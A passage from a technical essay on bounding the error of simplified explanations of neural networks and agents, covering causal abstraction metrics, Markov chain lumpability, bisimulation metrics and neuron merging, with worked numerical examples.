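Rischel and Weichwald discuss the same issue with total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipoprotein. Total cholesterol may be a good simplification if doctors change it only by prescribing a few diets with similar effects on both kinds, but the error can be higher if they can prescribe any diet.

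Experimental evidence suggests that disturbing the parts an explanation omits helps reveal its errors. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, from gases to a computer processor, for which researchers agree on a correct explanation. It also included broken explanations to check which measures detected the errors. In one controlled test, the output is on if m is on, or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is on. The explanation mentions only m. Measures that left a and b alone missed their effect on the output, while versions of the paper's own measure that injected noise into them detected it. In another test, an explanation of predator and prey numbers left out a resource that affects the prey. The paper's measure scored the error near 0 without such noise and near 1 with it.

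The noise can also raise the error of a correct explanation. In one system, an internal variable M can take the values 0 to 3, but no ordinary input makes it 1 or 3. The correct explanation turns the output on when M is at least 2, and the broken one turns it on when M is at least 1. They differ only if someone sets M to 1. The noise sometimes pushed the system into such unreachable states and raised the correct explanation's error, which made the two explanations harder to tell apart.

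The error of an inexact abstraction can also depend on the direction of sampling. One can choose a high-level intervention and then a low-level one that carries it out, or choose a low-level intervention and translate it upwards. An exact abstraction has zero error either way. For a simulated gene network whose explanation had a rule reversed, starting at the high level gave a larger error because it reached the states where the rule fails, while starting at the low level reached only states that ordinary inputs produce.

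### Combining approximation and abstraction

People often simplify in stages. For example, one can derive the ideal gas law by assuming that particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replacing their kinetic energy with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues worked out how the order of the two steps affects the error.

Suppose we abstract first and then approximate. With the averaging map, the two-unit network has an exact explanation, H = 0.9x and Y = 2H. Rounding 0.9 up to 1 gives our usual explanation and changes the state by at most 0.2. The rounded explanation is within 0.2 of the translated network because the exact explanation matches that network everywhere. In general, approximating an exact explanation with error α gives an approximate explanation of the network with the same error α.

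Now suppose approximation comes first. We replace the weight 0.8 with 1.0, and the usual explanation describes this idealised network exactly. But α is now a distance between two states of the network, and translating them with τ may stretch it. The bound becomes kα, where

k = max of d_high( τ(s), τ(s′) ) / d_low( s, s′ )

and s and s′ are the states that the original and idealised networks reach in the same context under the same intervention. At x = 1 these are (0.8, 1.0, 1.8) and (1.0, 1.0, 2.0). If we again use the largest difference as the distance, it is 0.2 both before and after translation. The ratio is also 1 for smaller x, so here k = 1 and nothing is lost.

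k can easily be larger. Suppose τ records only whether the output is at least 1.9, as 0 or 1. At x = 1 the outputs 1.8 and 2.0 become 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.2 becomes 1. If the two outputs were on either side of the threshold and only 0.001 apart, τ would multiply the distance by 1,000. This can happen in explanations with yes-or-no variables whenever the network's values are close to a threshold, so a tight approximation of the network's activations may guarantee very little about the explanation's variables.

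A similar problem arises when someone explains a network with a circuit and then the circuit with a simple algorithm, because for some measures two small errors can give a large total. Rischel and Weichwald show this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to compare a predicted distribution with a reference one. They start with a model in which two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. For a particular pair of settings, removing the influence of one air conditioner gives a second model with a divergence of 0.22 from the first. Removing the influence of the other gives a third model with a divergence of 0.39 from the second. The divergence between the first model and the third is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two steps. They also prove that there is no limit to how far the total can exceed the sum.

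With their Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. They prove that with this distance the total never exceeds the sum of the two steps' errors. The proof would also work for a distance based on a metric like the one above, as long as the maps don't stretch distances. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proves a similar bound for average errors, using another distance between probability distributions and assuming that the interventions tested at the different levels match up.

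### An error that better equations can't remove

Adjusting the equations of a slightly inaccurate explanation can sometimes correct it. In the small network, changing H = x to H = 0.9x removes the error completely. Beckers and colleagues give an example where adjusting the equations can't work.

The low-level model is a chain of three binary variables. X1 copies the input, X2 copies X1, and X3 copies X2. The explanation merges X1 and X3 into one variable, Y1, which keeps both values, and Y2 stands for X2. The allowed interventions set both X1 and X3 or neither, and they can set X2 freely.

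Let the input be 0. If we set X1 to 1 and X3 to 0, X2 becomes 1. If we set X1 to 0 and X3 to 1, X2 stays 0. So Y2 has to depend on Y1. But X3 becomes 1 if we set X2 to 1 and 0 if we set X2 to 0, so Y1 also has to depend on Y2. The definition of a causal model used here forbids such loops. An explanation that keeps only one of these dependences fails the tests that need the other.

The map is constructive, and the explanation still keeps every value in the original model. The problem is that Y1 contains one variable from before Y2 and one from after it. The same problem could arise if someone merged a unit in an early layer of a network with one in a late layer and kept a separate variable for something in between. They would have to change the clusters, because fitting the equations differently would not fix it.

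One can also ask whether a different network would make the explanation exact. For constructive maps the answer is always yes. Beckers and colleagues prove that one can find new equations for the low-level variables under which the explanation is an exact abstraction. In the running example this could mean changing the weight 0.8 to 1.0. But the theorem puts no limit on how much the equations have to change, so it is not much reassurance that an explanation is exactly right about some network. (Without a constructive map even this can fail. Their example uses a map that records only whether neighbouring variables differ.)

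### A general scheme and its freedom

The graded score that Geiger and colleagues use in place of exact abstraction is a general scheme for such measures. If Sim compares two states, P is the distribution of expected interventions and S is the summary statistic, the score is

S over i drawn from P of Sim( τ(network under i), explanation under ω(i) )

and the explanation is an η-approximate abstraction if the score is above a cutoff η. (This assumes that high scores are good. If Sim is a distance, as in the addition example, the score should be below the cutoff.) Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, P covers interchange interventions, and S is the mean.

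But this much freedom lets an author pick a measure that makes the explanation look good. On the small network, with x uniform and both hidden units copied together, interchange intervention accuracy is 0%, because 1.8x and 2x are equal only at x = 0. It rises to 89% if we round both outputs to the nearest whole number, and to 100% if we record only whether each output exceeds 3.

Choosing τ_U is a less obvious way to make the error look smaller. Beckers and colleagues automatically use the best τ_U because they think the choice doesn't play a major role. In the running example, no τ_U can improve the worst case, since the explanation outputs 2 for some input and the network never outputs more than 1.8. No τ_U can improve the average error either, because the explanation's mean output is 1.0 and the network's is 0.9. But suppose we pair each network input x with x − 0.025 in the explanation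 and wrap the smallest inputs around to the top of the range, which keeps x uniform, as the definition requires. The chance of an error of at least 0.15 then falls from 25% to 2.5%, although the network's smallest inputs now have errors of almost 2.

A simplified model that explains nothing can also get a good score, as Jenner's single-state model does. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives an example in which such a model gets a lower error than a more useful explanation. Authors therefore need to report what an explanation can still distinguish along with its error.

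The faithfulness score of a circuit in a language model can depend heavily on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a published circuit for working out which of two people receives an object. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's performance remains. The score changed depending on whether the test replaced a component's activation with its average or with an activation from another prompt, and on whether it disabled whole components or only the connections between them. Using more prompts to compute the average also raised the score. The version of the test closest to the original hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone did better than the whole model by that measure.

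This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice is defensible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices and traces the effects through to a statement that a company might file with a regulator. According to its subtitle, circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation". The paper also cites earlier work showing that people can inflate two common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, without changing the model's predictions or the explanation.

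Agreeing on one standard score would stop authors from choosing whichever score makes their explanation look best, but the standard itself could be bad. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits under three scores and kept everything else fixed. All three scores sometimes ranked the circuit that behaved worse higher than the other.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) partly defends the freedom to choose a measure. It rewrites eight existing measures in a common form and argues that the idea of faithfulness is not fully specified. People who use different measures may therefore be asking different legitimate questions, and technical work cannot show that one measure is right for every purpose.

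I think this is correct, but it is a reason to state the choices, ideally before computing the score. For the small network, an author could write that the output is within 0.2 of the prediction for every x between 0 and 1, and that the prediction is exact when someone sets both hidden units and reads H as their average. A reader who plans to change only h1 can then see that the claim doesn't cover that change.

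## How errors add up over many steps

An error of 0.2 on one run may be tolerable, but many models run repeatedly, with each output feeding into the next input. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code, receives the result of each action before it selects another. An explanation that is slightly wrong about each step could be badly wrong about the result after a thousand steps, or the errors could fade along the way. The mathematics for telling these cases apart comes from the study of Markov chains and is much older than the effort to explain neural networks.

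### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A language model that picks its tokens at random is a Markov chain if we count the entire text so far as the state. This chain has far too many states to study, so we might merge them into a few blocks, such as "on topic" and "off topic". The state map τ sends each state to its block.

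The blocks themselves may not form a Markov chain. Suppose an agent has two on-task states, 1 and 2, and one off-task state, 3. If it goes off task more often from state 2 than from state 1, knowing that it is on task isn't enough to predict its next step. Its history also matters, because it helps show which on-task state the agent is in.

In their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave a condition that removes this problem. Any two states in the same block must have the same total probability of moving into each block. This is strong lumpability, and it guarantees that the merged process is an exact Markov chain wherever the system starts. It is also the commuting square again, since taking a step and then merging gives the same probabilities as merging and then taking a step. (Weak lumpability asks only that the merged process be a Markov chain for some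 starting distribution.)

Systems estimated from data rarely meet the condition exactly. Suppose the agent's probability of being on task at the next step is 0.90 from state 1, 0.88 from state 2 and 0.50 from state 3. The explanation merges states 1 and 2 into a block with the row (0.90, 0.10), meaning a 90% chance of staying on task and a 10% chance of leaving. State 3 keeps its row, (0.50, 0.50).

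The local error ε is the largest one-step mismatch from any single state. States 1 and 3 have none. For state 2, the absolute differences sum to |0.88 − 0.90| + |0.12 − 0.10| = 0.04, so ε = 0.04.

### At most ε per step

Let q be the true probabilities of the blocks after t steps, m the explanation's probabilities for them, and M the table of the explanation's transition probabilities. After one more step, the difference between the two is

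new difference = (q − m)M + mismatch

The term (q − m)M is the old difference carried forward one step by the explanation's chain. A Markov chain only moves probability around, so surpluses and shortfalls can cancel but can't grow. A layer of a neural network can enlarge an error, which is why layers need separate treatment. The mismatch arises because the agent's transitions from the states it occupies aren't exactly those the merged row predicts. This mismatch is an average of the single-state mismatches, so it is at most ε.

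Each step therefore adds at most ε. If both descriptions start the same, the total error after t steps is at most tε, or 0.04t for the agent. The summed absolute difference between two probability distributions is never more than 2, so the agent's bound is useless from step 50 onwards.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove a more general bound of this kind. Their simplified model has to predict the probability of every original state, so it also needs fixed weights for splitting a block's probability among its members. The error after k steps is then at most

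starting error + k × local error

The starting error comes from misdescribing the initial distribution. The local error compares complete distributions over the original states, so it is a stricter test than the one above. Suppose states 1 and 2 each stay on task with probability 0.90 by not moving, and the simplified model splits the block's probability evenly between them. The chain is now strongly lumpable, and the explanation's block probabilities are exact. But if state 3 always re-enters the block through state 1, the even split is wrong, and the local error in Michel and Siegle's sense is 0.5. Someone who only wants to predict blocks should therefore measure the error on blocks.

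A tighter version of the bound weights each block's local error by how likely the simplified chain is to be in that block. Michel and Siegle also show that if the local error isn't zero and the splitting weights aren't negative, some starting distribution makes the error after the first step exactly as large as the bound allows. They prove this for one step only, so it doesn't follow that errors keep growing at that rate.

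### Chains that forget

In the agent example the errors soon stop growing. Suppose the explanation puts the probability of being on task 0.1 too high. One step later, this mistake has shrunk to 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.04, because the two rows of M differ by only 0.4. An old error therefore shrinks to 0.4 of its size at every step while the new mismatch adds at most 0.04:

0.04 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.04 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.067

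However long the agent runs, the error can't exceed 0.067.

For comparison, we can work out the real error in a bad case, where the agent starts in state 2 and always uses state 2 when it is on task:

| Steps | Simple bound | Bound with forgetting | Real error in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
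| 50 | 2.00 | 0.067 | 0.054 |

The real error stays a little below the forgetting bound because the agent is off task about a fifth of the time, and state 3 causes no new mismatch.

Setting the merged row to (0.89, 0.11), halfway between the rows of states 1 and 2, would also lower the local error to 0.02 and the forgetting bound to 0.02/0.61, or about 0.033.

This derivation separates the mismatch from the rate of forgetting. The mismatch only has to be small on states that the network actually visits, and one can measure it there by running the network. The rate of forgetting is a property of M, the explanation's own small table, so one can calculate it without the network.

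A small local error can still produce a large long-run error if errors fade slowly in the chain. Suppose the explanation gives the agent a 0.001 chance of leaving the task at each step and a 0.001 chance of returning, but the true chance of leaving is 0.002. The local error is 0.002, twenty times smaller than before. In the long run, however, the explanation predicts that the agent is on task half the time, when it is actually on task a third of the time. Summed over the two states, the difference is 0.33. Small mismatches accumulate because an old error keeps 99.8% of its size at each step. An explanation of a system that rarely changes its mode of behaviour therefore needs very accurate switching probabilities.

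Michel and Siegle's local error limits how much the predicted long-run distribution would change if the true chain ran for one more step starting from that distribution, but it doesn't limit how far the prediction is from the true long-run distribution. In one three-state example, the local error is 0.344 and the distance from the true distribution is 0.351. With different splitting weights for the same chain, the local error is 0.25 even though the long-run prediction is exactly right.

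### Zero local error from a useless model

Jenner's single-state model, which explains nothing, can also have a local error of zero. This happens if it splits its probability according to the system's true long-run distribution, which doesn't change from one step to the next. The model then predicts that distribution at every step. All of its inaccuracy is in the starting error, which is large if the system starts in a particular state.

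The same trick works with more states. Michel and Siegle prove that for any number of states below the original number, there is a reduction with either that many states or one more that has zero local error, provided its "states" can be arbitrary weighted mixtures of the original ones. Sonnentag's bachelor's thesis, *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025), builds an algorithm on such mixtures. When its reductions are free of error, they are also as small as possible, and it found usable reductions of some chains for which a competing method found none. But the weights can be negative, so it may be impossible to say what being in one of these mixed states means. Such reductions can save computing time, but I doubt they would help anyone understand a network.

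### Measuring how different two states are

Researchers model agents with Markov decision processes, which add actions and rewards to a Markov chain. In each state the agent picks an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities for the next state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The value of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards for an agent that acts as well as possible from there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

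The reward can measure something an analyst cares about, whether or not the agent wants it. For example, an analyst worried about one kind of harmful act could assign a reward of 1 each time it happens. An agent's expected total reward is then the expected discounted number of those acts.

Lumpability carries over to decision processes under the name of bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object that this is too strict for practical use. The probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates, and the slightest change in one of them can make two equivalent states count as different. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

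d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ (1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · T(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

Here r is the reward and P is the distribution over next states. T is the transport distance, which treats the two distributions as piles of sand and finds the cheapest way to reshape one into the other. Moving one unit of probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v). (The definition also allows other weights than 1 − γ and γ.)

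Because d appears on both sides of its definition, we calculate it by starting with all distances at zero, computing the right-hand side, putting the results back in, and repeating. The distances rise towards a fixed point, where another round changes nothing, and after n rounds they are within γ^n of it. Getting within 0.01 takes 44 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and there is only one action. State v earns a reward of 1 at every step and state u earns nothing forever, so the distance between them is 1. States s and t earn no immediate reward. The system moves from s to v with probability 0.10 and from t to v with probability 0.12, and otherwise moves to u. Exact bisimulation classifies s and t only as different. The metric measures how much they differ: 0.02 of probability must be moved over a distance of 1, and this is discounted by γ because it happens one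 step in the future, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

Ferns and colleagues prove that the metric limits the difference in value:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / (1 − γ)

In the example this gives 0.018/0.1 = 0.18. The values of s and t are 0.90 and 1.08, so the bound is exactly right.

Transport distance takes longer to compute than total variation, but it can be far more informative, because total variation only adds up the differences in probability and ignores how similar the states are. Suppose s leads to a state with a permanent reward of 1, and t to a state with a permanent reward of 0.99. Under total variation, these two states are entirely different, so the bound on the difference in value is 9, out of a possible 10. Transport distance gives a bound of 0.09, which is the true difference.

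One can simplify a decision process by choosing a few seed states and merging each seed with the states within ε of it. The value of a merged state differs from that of any of its members by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, Ferns and colleagues compared the real error with this bound and with a tighter one that uses average distances within each cluster. As ε grew, the tighter bound had much the same shape as the real error, but both bounds became looser as γ rose. At high γ, the metric based on total variation jumped from merging nothing to merging everything, but it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

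### What it costs to act on a simplified model

Someone may also want to use a simplified process to decide what to do. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) ask how much value is lost by finding the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the simplified process and following it in the original.

Their main case merges states when every action has nearly the same value in each of them, to within ε. An action's value here means the expected discounted reward for taking it and then acting optimally. The loss is at most

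2ε / (1 − γ)²

In the proof, the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from two sums over future steps. Merging changes the values by up to ε at each step, and over a discounted future these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in the simplified process can therefore be worse than the best action by up to twice that amount, because the simplified process may overvalue the first and undervalue the second. The agent can make this mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor.

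| γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss | Bound is useless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | ε = 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | ε = 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | ε = 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000ε | ε = 0.0005 |

The last column gives the point where the bound reaches the highest possible value and no longer rules anything out. For γ = 0.95, this happens when the merged states differ in value by only 0.125% of the maximum.

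This way of merging preserves how good each action is, but it may not preserve what happens. A state where the best action leads to the kitchen can merge with one where it leads to the garage, if both are worth the same. For an explanation of how a system works, the more relevant case in the paper merges states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. Its bound is much weaker:

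2ε · (1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where N is the number of original states. N appears because the tolerance applies to each merged state separately, and small mismatches can add up across many of them. With 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is useless from about ε = 0.000013. Abel and colleagues also cover two cases that merge states by the relative values of their actions, and those bounds contain a third factor of 1/(1 − γ) as well.

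They ran experiments on the main case in five simulated tasks with γ = 0.95:

- In a chain of 10 states, merging lost no value.
- In a grid with hidden mines, it lost almost none.
- In a grid where moving up is always best, 40 states shrank to 10 at no cost, because all the cells in a row have the same action values.
- In a taxi task with 626 states, merging kept the full value for ε up to 0.025. After that the value fell sharply.
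- In a random process with 100 states, no two states were exactly alike, so exact merging achieved nothing. Approximate merging reduced the number of states and the value smoothly.

Abel and colleagues explain the taxi result by the nature of the task, which pays a reward only when the passengers reach their destinations. Once the merging has blurred a distinction that the taxi needs, it can't finish and earns nothing. The random process has many nearly optimal policies, so losing information about the best one does less harm. (The experiments also required solving each task completely before simplifying it. They show how much merging is possible, not how to find it cheaply.)

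### Comparing two different processes

The original bisimulation metric compares states within one process, but a network and its explanation are two processes. An older workaround treats them as separate halves of one large process. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines the distance between a state of one process and a state of the other directly. The formula is nearly the same as the original, but it omits the factor 1 − γ on rewards, so the distance is in units of value and bounds the difference in value without any conversion. It also requires fewer comparisons than the workaround, because the number of pairs is the product of the two processes' sizes instead of the square of their sum.

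Like Rischel and Weichwald's distance, the new metric satisfies a triangle inequality, so the total error from simplifying in two stages is at most the sum of the two errors. Tao and colleagues use this property to halve an earlier bound on the error from merging states. If every state is within σ of the state that represents it, the values in the simplified process are off by at most σ/(1 − γ), down from 2σ/(1 − γ).

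They also bound what happens when someone works out a policy in one process and uses it in another. If D is the largest distance between matched states and L is how far the policy falls short of the best one in the process where it was found, its shortfall in the new process is at most

2D/(1 − γ) + L · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

An extended version, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), allows the two processes to have different actions. It pairs each action with its closest counterpart in the other process and uses the worst of these matches. This suits explanations that merge actions as well as states.

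In the extended version, Tao and colleagues tested the policy bound on pairs of random processes with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of three discount factors. The bound held in every trial, while an earlier measure sometimes fell below the real shortfall. The much smaller quantity 2D, which omits the division by 1 − γ, also bounded the shortfall every time, but they have no proof that it always will. This result suggests that the policy bound is larger than necessary. However, each action in these processes could lead to half of all the states, so the influence of earlier states probably fades quickly. I would want to see the same test on processes where that influence fades slowly before relying on 2D.

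Both papers include a version of the metric for a fixed policy, which compares the rewards and transitions that one way of acting produces. This version is probably the most useful for explaining a trained model, because the model's policy is already set and we want to know what the model will do, not what an ideal agent would do.

The guarantees require many samples when people have to estimate the transition probabilities. For 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula from Tao and colleagues requires about 6 million samples of every action in every state to estimate the distances to within 1 (out of a maximum of 10) with 95% confidence.

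*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) makes the metric easier to compute by showing that it equals the value of a game played on pairs of states. One player picks the action that makes the two states look most different, and an opponent picks the way to transport the probability that keeps the difference smallest. Standard methods for such games apply, and for a fixed discount factor the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the process. In experiments, this approach was more efficient than the usual repeated updating.

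The game still needs a position for every pair of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts, so nobody can compute the metric for a language model's full set of states. Computing it is practical for small models already extracted from a network, but then the extraction error must be estimated separately.

### A thousand steps

Suppose someone tests an explanation of an agent one step at a time and finds that it predicts the wrong action 0.1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong prediction in 1,000 steps is

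1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To get this down to 1%, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, so the error rate per step doesn't determine how many runs contain an error. For example, if each run has 1,000 steps and the explanation fails at every step in one run out of a thousand and never in the others, the rate per step is 0.1% and 99.9% of runs contain no error. If it fails exactly once in every run, the rate is also 0.1%, but every run contains an error. Anyone who cares about whole runs should therefore also report the share of runs with an error.

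How much a wrong prediction matters depends on what the explanation is for. A monitor that receives the agent's real history at each step can recover from a mistake, so its error rate stays at 0.1%. A forecast made at the start has to build on its own predictions, so after its first mistake it describes a history that didn't happen. Whether it recovers depends on how quickly the effects of earlier steps fade. If an agent is sorting unrelated emails, a mistake about the tenth email has no effect on the forecast for the eleventh. But an agent writing a large program keeps building on its early design choices, and a forecast that gets one of them wrong may never recover.

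Discounting can hide this problem. With γ = 0.95, an event at step 100 counts for 0.6% of what it would count for now, and an event at step 1,000 counts for practically nothing, so a small discounted error doesn't rule out large errors late in a long run. Raising γ to 0.999 gives step 1,000 significant weight again, but then the bound from Abel and colleagues on acting from a simplified model is useless unless ε is below 0.0005. Tao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their results, since most of their bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1. For a run of known length, it is better to drop the discount and bound the error at each step directly, as in the Markov chain example.

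Irreversible actions are the hardest case. Suppose an explanation implies that an agent will never delete its backups, but the agent actually deletes them with probability 0.001 at each step. The local error is 0.002. Earlier errors don't fade, because a deleted backup stays deleted. After 100 steps, the simple bound allows a total error of 0.2, and the actual error is 0.19. After 1,000 steps, there is a 63% chance that the backups are gone, while the explanation still implies a chance of zero.

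## How errors grow through the layers of a network

A layer of a neural network, unlike a step of a Markov chain, can enlarge an error in its input. We therefore have to follow an explanation's error through every layer to bound it at the output.

Control engineers faced a similar problem when they replaced a detailed model of a machine with a simpler one. Girard and Pappas (2007) developed a general framework for it in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, and other researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks.

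### Following every move within δ

A system in this framework has states, labelled moves between states, and an observation for each state, which is the part an outsider can see. One system simulates another if it can copy everything the other does. This means that the two start in matched states, matched states have the same observation, and whenever the second system moves, the first has a move with the same label that leads to matched states again. If each system can copy the other under the same matching, they are bisimilar.

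Copying requires more than having the same possible histories. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another picks the drink at random as soon as the coin drops. Both can produce "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee". But after the coin drops, the second machine can serve only the drink it picked, so it can't copy the first if the customer chooses the other one.

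This difference disappears in deterministic systems, where the current state and the label determine the next state. Girard and Pappas state that two deterministic systems are bisimilar exactly when they have the same trajectories, which are sequences of labels and observations. A feed-forward network is deterministic for any given input, and so are most explanations of one. When both are deterministic, exact bisimilarity only requires their observations to agree at every layer for every input.

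The approximate version allows the observations of matched states to differ by up to δ. For every step either system can take, the other must still have a step that leads to another pair of matched states, so the observations start and stay within δ of each other. δ therefore bounds the error throughout the run, whereas the local error from the previous section covers a single step. The triangle inequality holds here too, so when a system is simplified in stages, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each stage.

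The smallest δ that works is a distance between the two systems. Girard and Pappas define several such distances and prove that they come in a fixed order:

reachable sets ≤ trajectories ≤ simulation ≤ bisimulation

The reachable set contains every observation a system can ever produce. Safety depends on the distance between two systems' reachable sets, but this is usually the hardest distance to compute, so people compute one of the larger distances and use it as an upper bound. For deterministic systems, the trajectory and bisimulation distances are equal when both are measured in both directions, so the bisimulation distance gives just as tight a bound.

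Even the simulation distance can be hard to compute exactly. Girard and Pappas bound it with a simulation function, which assigns a number to each pair of states, one from each system. The number must be at least the distance between the two states' observations, and for every move the first system can make, the second must have a move that keeps the number from rising. The second system can then always keep the distance between observations at or below the number's starting value. The overview *Approximate Bisimulation* describes these conditions as Lyapunov-type inequalities, after the Lyapunov functions that engineers use to prove a machine stable.

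### The safety-margin rule

If the simple system can follow every move of the original to within δ, then every output of the original is within δ of an output the simple system can produce. So if the simple system always stays more than δ away from every unsafe output, the original never produces an unsafe output.

The original doesn't have to follow the simple system. For example, the explanation "Y is somewhere between 1.5x and 2x" can follow our two-unit network exactly, because 1.8x is in that range. The network can't follow the explanation down to 1.5x, and misses by up to 0.3, but this is harmless because extra possibilities only make the explanation look more dangerous than the network is. However, the proof fails if the explanation leaves out something the network can do.

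Suppose that outputs above 2.5 are unsafe. The usual explanation, Y = 2x, never outputs more than 2, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The true error is at most 0.2, so the network is safe.

Girard and Pappas tried the rule on a linear system with 100 dimensions. The system was safe, and computing its reachable set took 51 seconds on a computer of the time. They then simplified it in two ways:

| Model | Time | Result |
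|---|---|---|
| 6 dimensions | under 1 second | error bound too large to decide |
| 10 dimensions | about 4 seconds | original proved safe |

The six-dimensional model might have been enough if the original had been further from the unsafe region, because a cruder explanation can be adequate when a system has a large safety margin.

The choice of which dimensions to keep also mattered. The original system had six unstable directions, in which small differences grow over time, and both simplified models kept all six. They discarded only stable directions, in which differences die out. The ten-dimensional model also kept the four stable directions in which differences die out most slowly.

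### Merging neurons that are nearly alike

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies bisimulation to the units of a network. Two units in a layer can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias (the constant a unit adds to its input), and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged units in the layer before. For example, if the two units in a group both have the value v, a unit with incoming weights of 1 and 3 from them receives 4v, as does a unit with weights of 2 and 2. The merged unit's outgoing weights are the sums of its members' outgoing weights.

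Lumpability has a similar rule, but it compares the total probability of moving out to each block, while Prabhakar compares the total weight coming in from each group.

Few trained networks have many exact matches, so Prabhakar also defines δ-merging, which lets the biases and the summed weights differ by up to δ. One of the paper's examples merges two units with incoming weights 0.8 and 1.0, the same as in our small network, so δ = 0.2. The merged unit can take either weight, so our network has two possible explanations, 2·ReLU(0.8x) and 2·ReLU(x). We have been using the second.

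Prabhakar first bounds the error added by one layer. Suppose each merged unit is within ε of all the units it replaces. After the next layer, the error is at most

ε′ = aε + b

with

a = L · n · w

b = L · (g · v + 1) · δ

Here L is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The previous layer has n units in g groups, v is the largest value any of its units takes, and w is the largest weight out of that layer. The term aε is the old error after passing through the layer, and b is the new error from merging units that aren't identical. The 1 in b allows for differences in the biases.

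To chain the layers together, Prabhakar uses the largest a and b for the whole network and doubles the old error each time. The doubling allows for two units that are each within ε of the merged value but on opposite sides of it. If the inputs match exactly, the error after k layers is at most

[(2a)^k − 1] · b / (2a − 1)

The printed theorem has (2/a)^k, but its derivation gives (2a)^k. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, also believe this is a typo. On the running example, the printed formula gives an error bound of zero, which is wrong.

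The corrected formula has the opposite problem. Our network has two hidden units and no weight above 1.0, so a = 2. For the largest value in any layer, the theorem uses the network's steepest slope times its largest input, which is 1.8. With one group per layer, b = (1.8 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.56. There are two layers of weights, so k = 2 and the bound is

(4² − 1) × 0.56 / 3 = 2.8

The true error is 0.2, fourteen times smaller than the bound of 2.8. Using the bound, we can say only that the output is at most 2 + 2.8 = 4.8, so we can't prove that it stays below 2.5.

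The bound loses precision at several steps. After the first layer, it allows an error of 0.56. Only 0.2 of this is actual error. Another 0.2 is for biases the network doesn't have, and 0.16 is for hidden values of up to 1.8, though they never exceed 1. The second layer then multiplies 0.56 by four. One factor of two covers the case where both hidden units are wrong by the full amount, though only h1 is wrong, and the other is the doubling. The formula then adds another 0.56 for merging in the output layer, although there is nothing to merge there.

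The doubling may be unnecessary, because the proof for one layer uses only the distance between the merged value and each original unit. Without the doubling, the bound would be 1.68, which is still too large to prove safety. The gap gets much worse with depth. With the same a and b, the published bound for ten layers is about 196,000. For a network with 50 units per layer and weights of up to 1, the bound multiplies the previous layer's error by 100 at each layer.

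### Why there may be no best merging

Exact merging always has a coarsest solution, which includes every merge that any other solution makes. Prabhakar's algorithm finds it by starting with all the units of a layer in one group and splitting groups until the rule holds.

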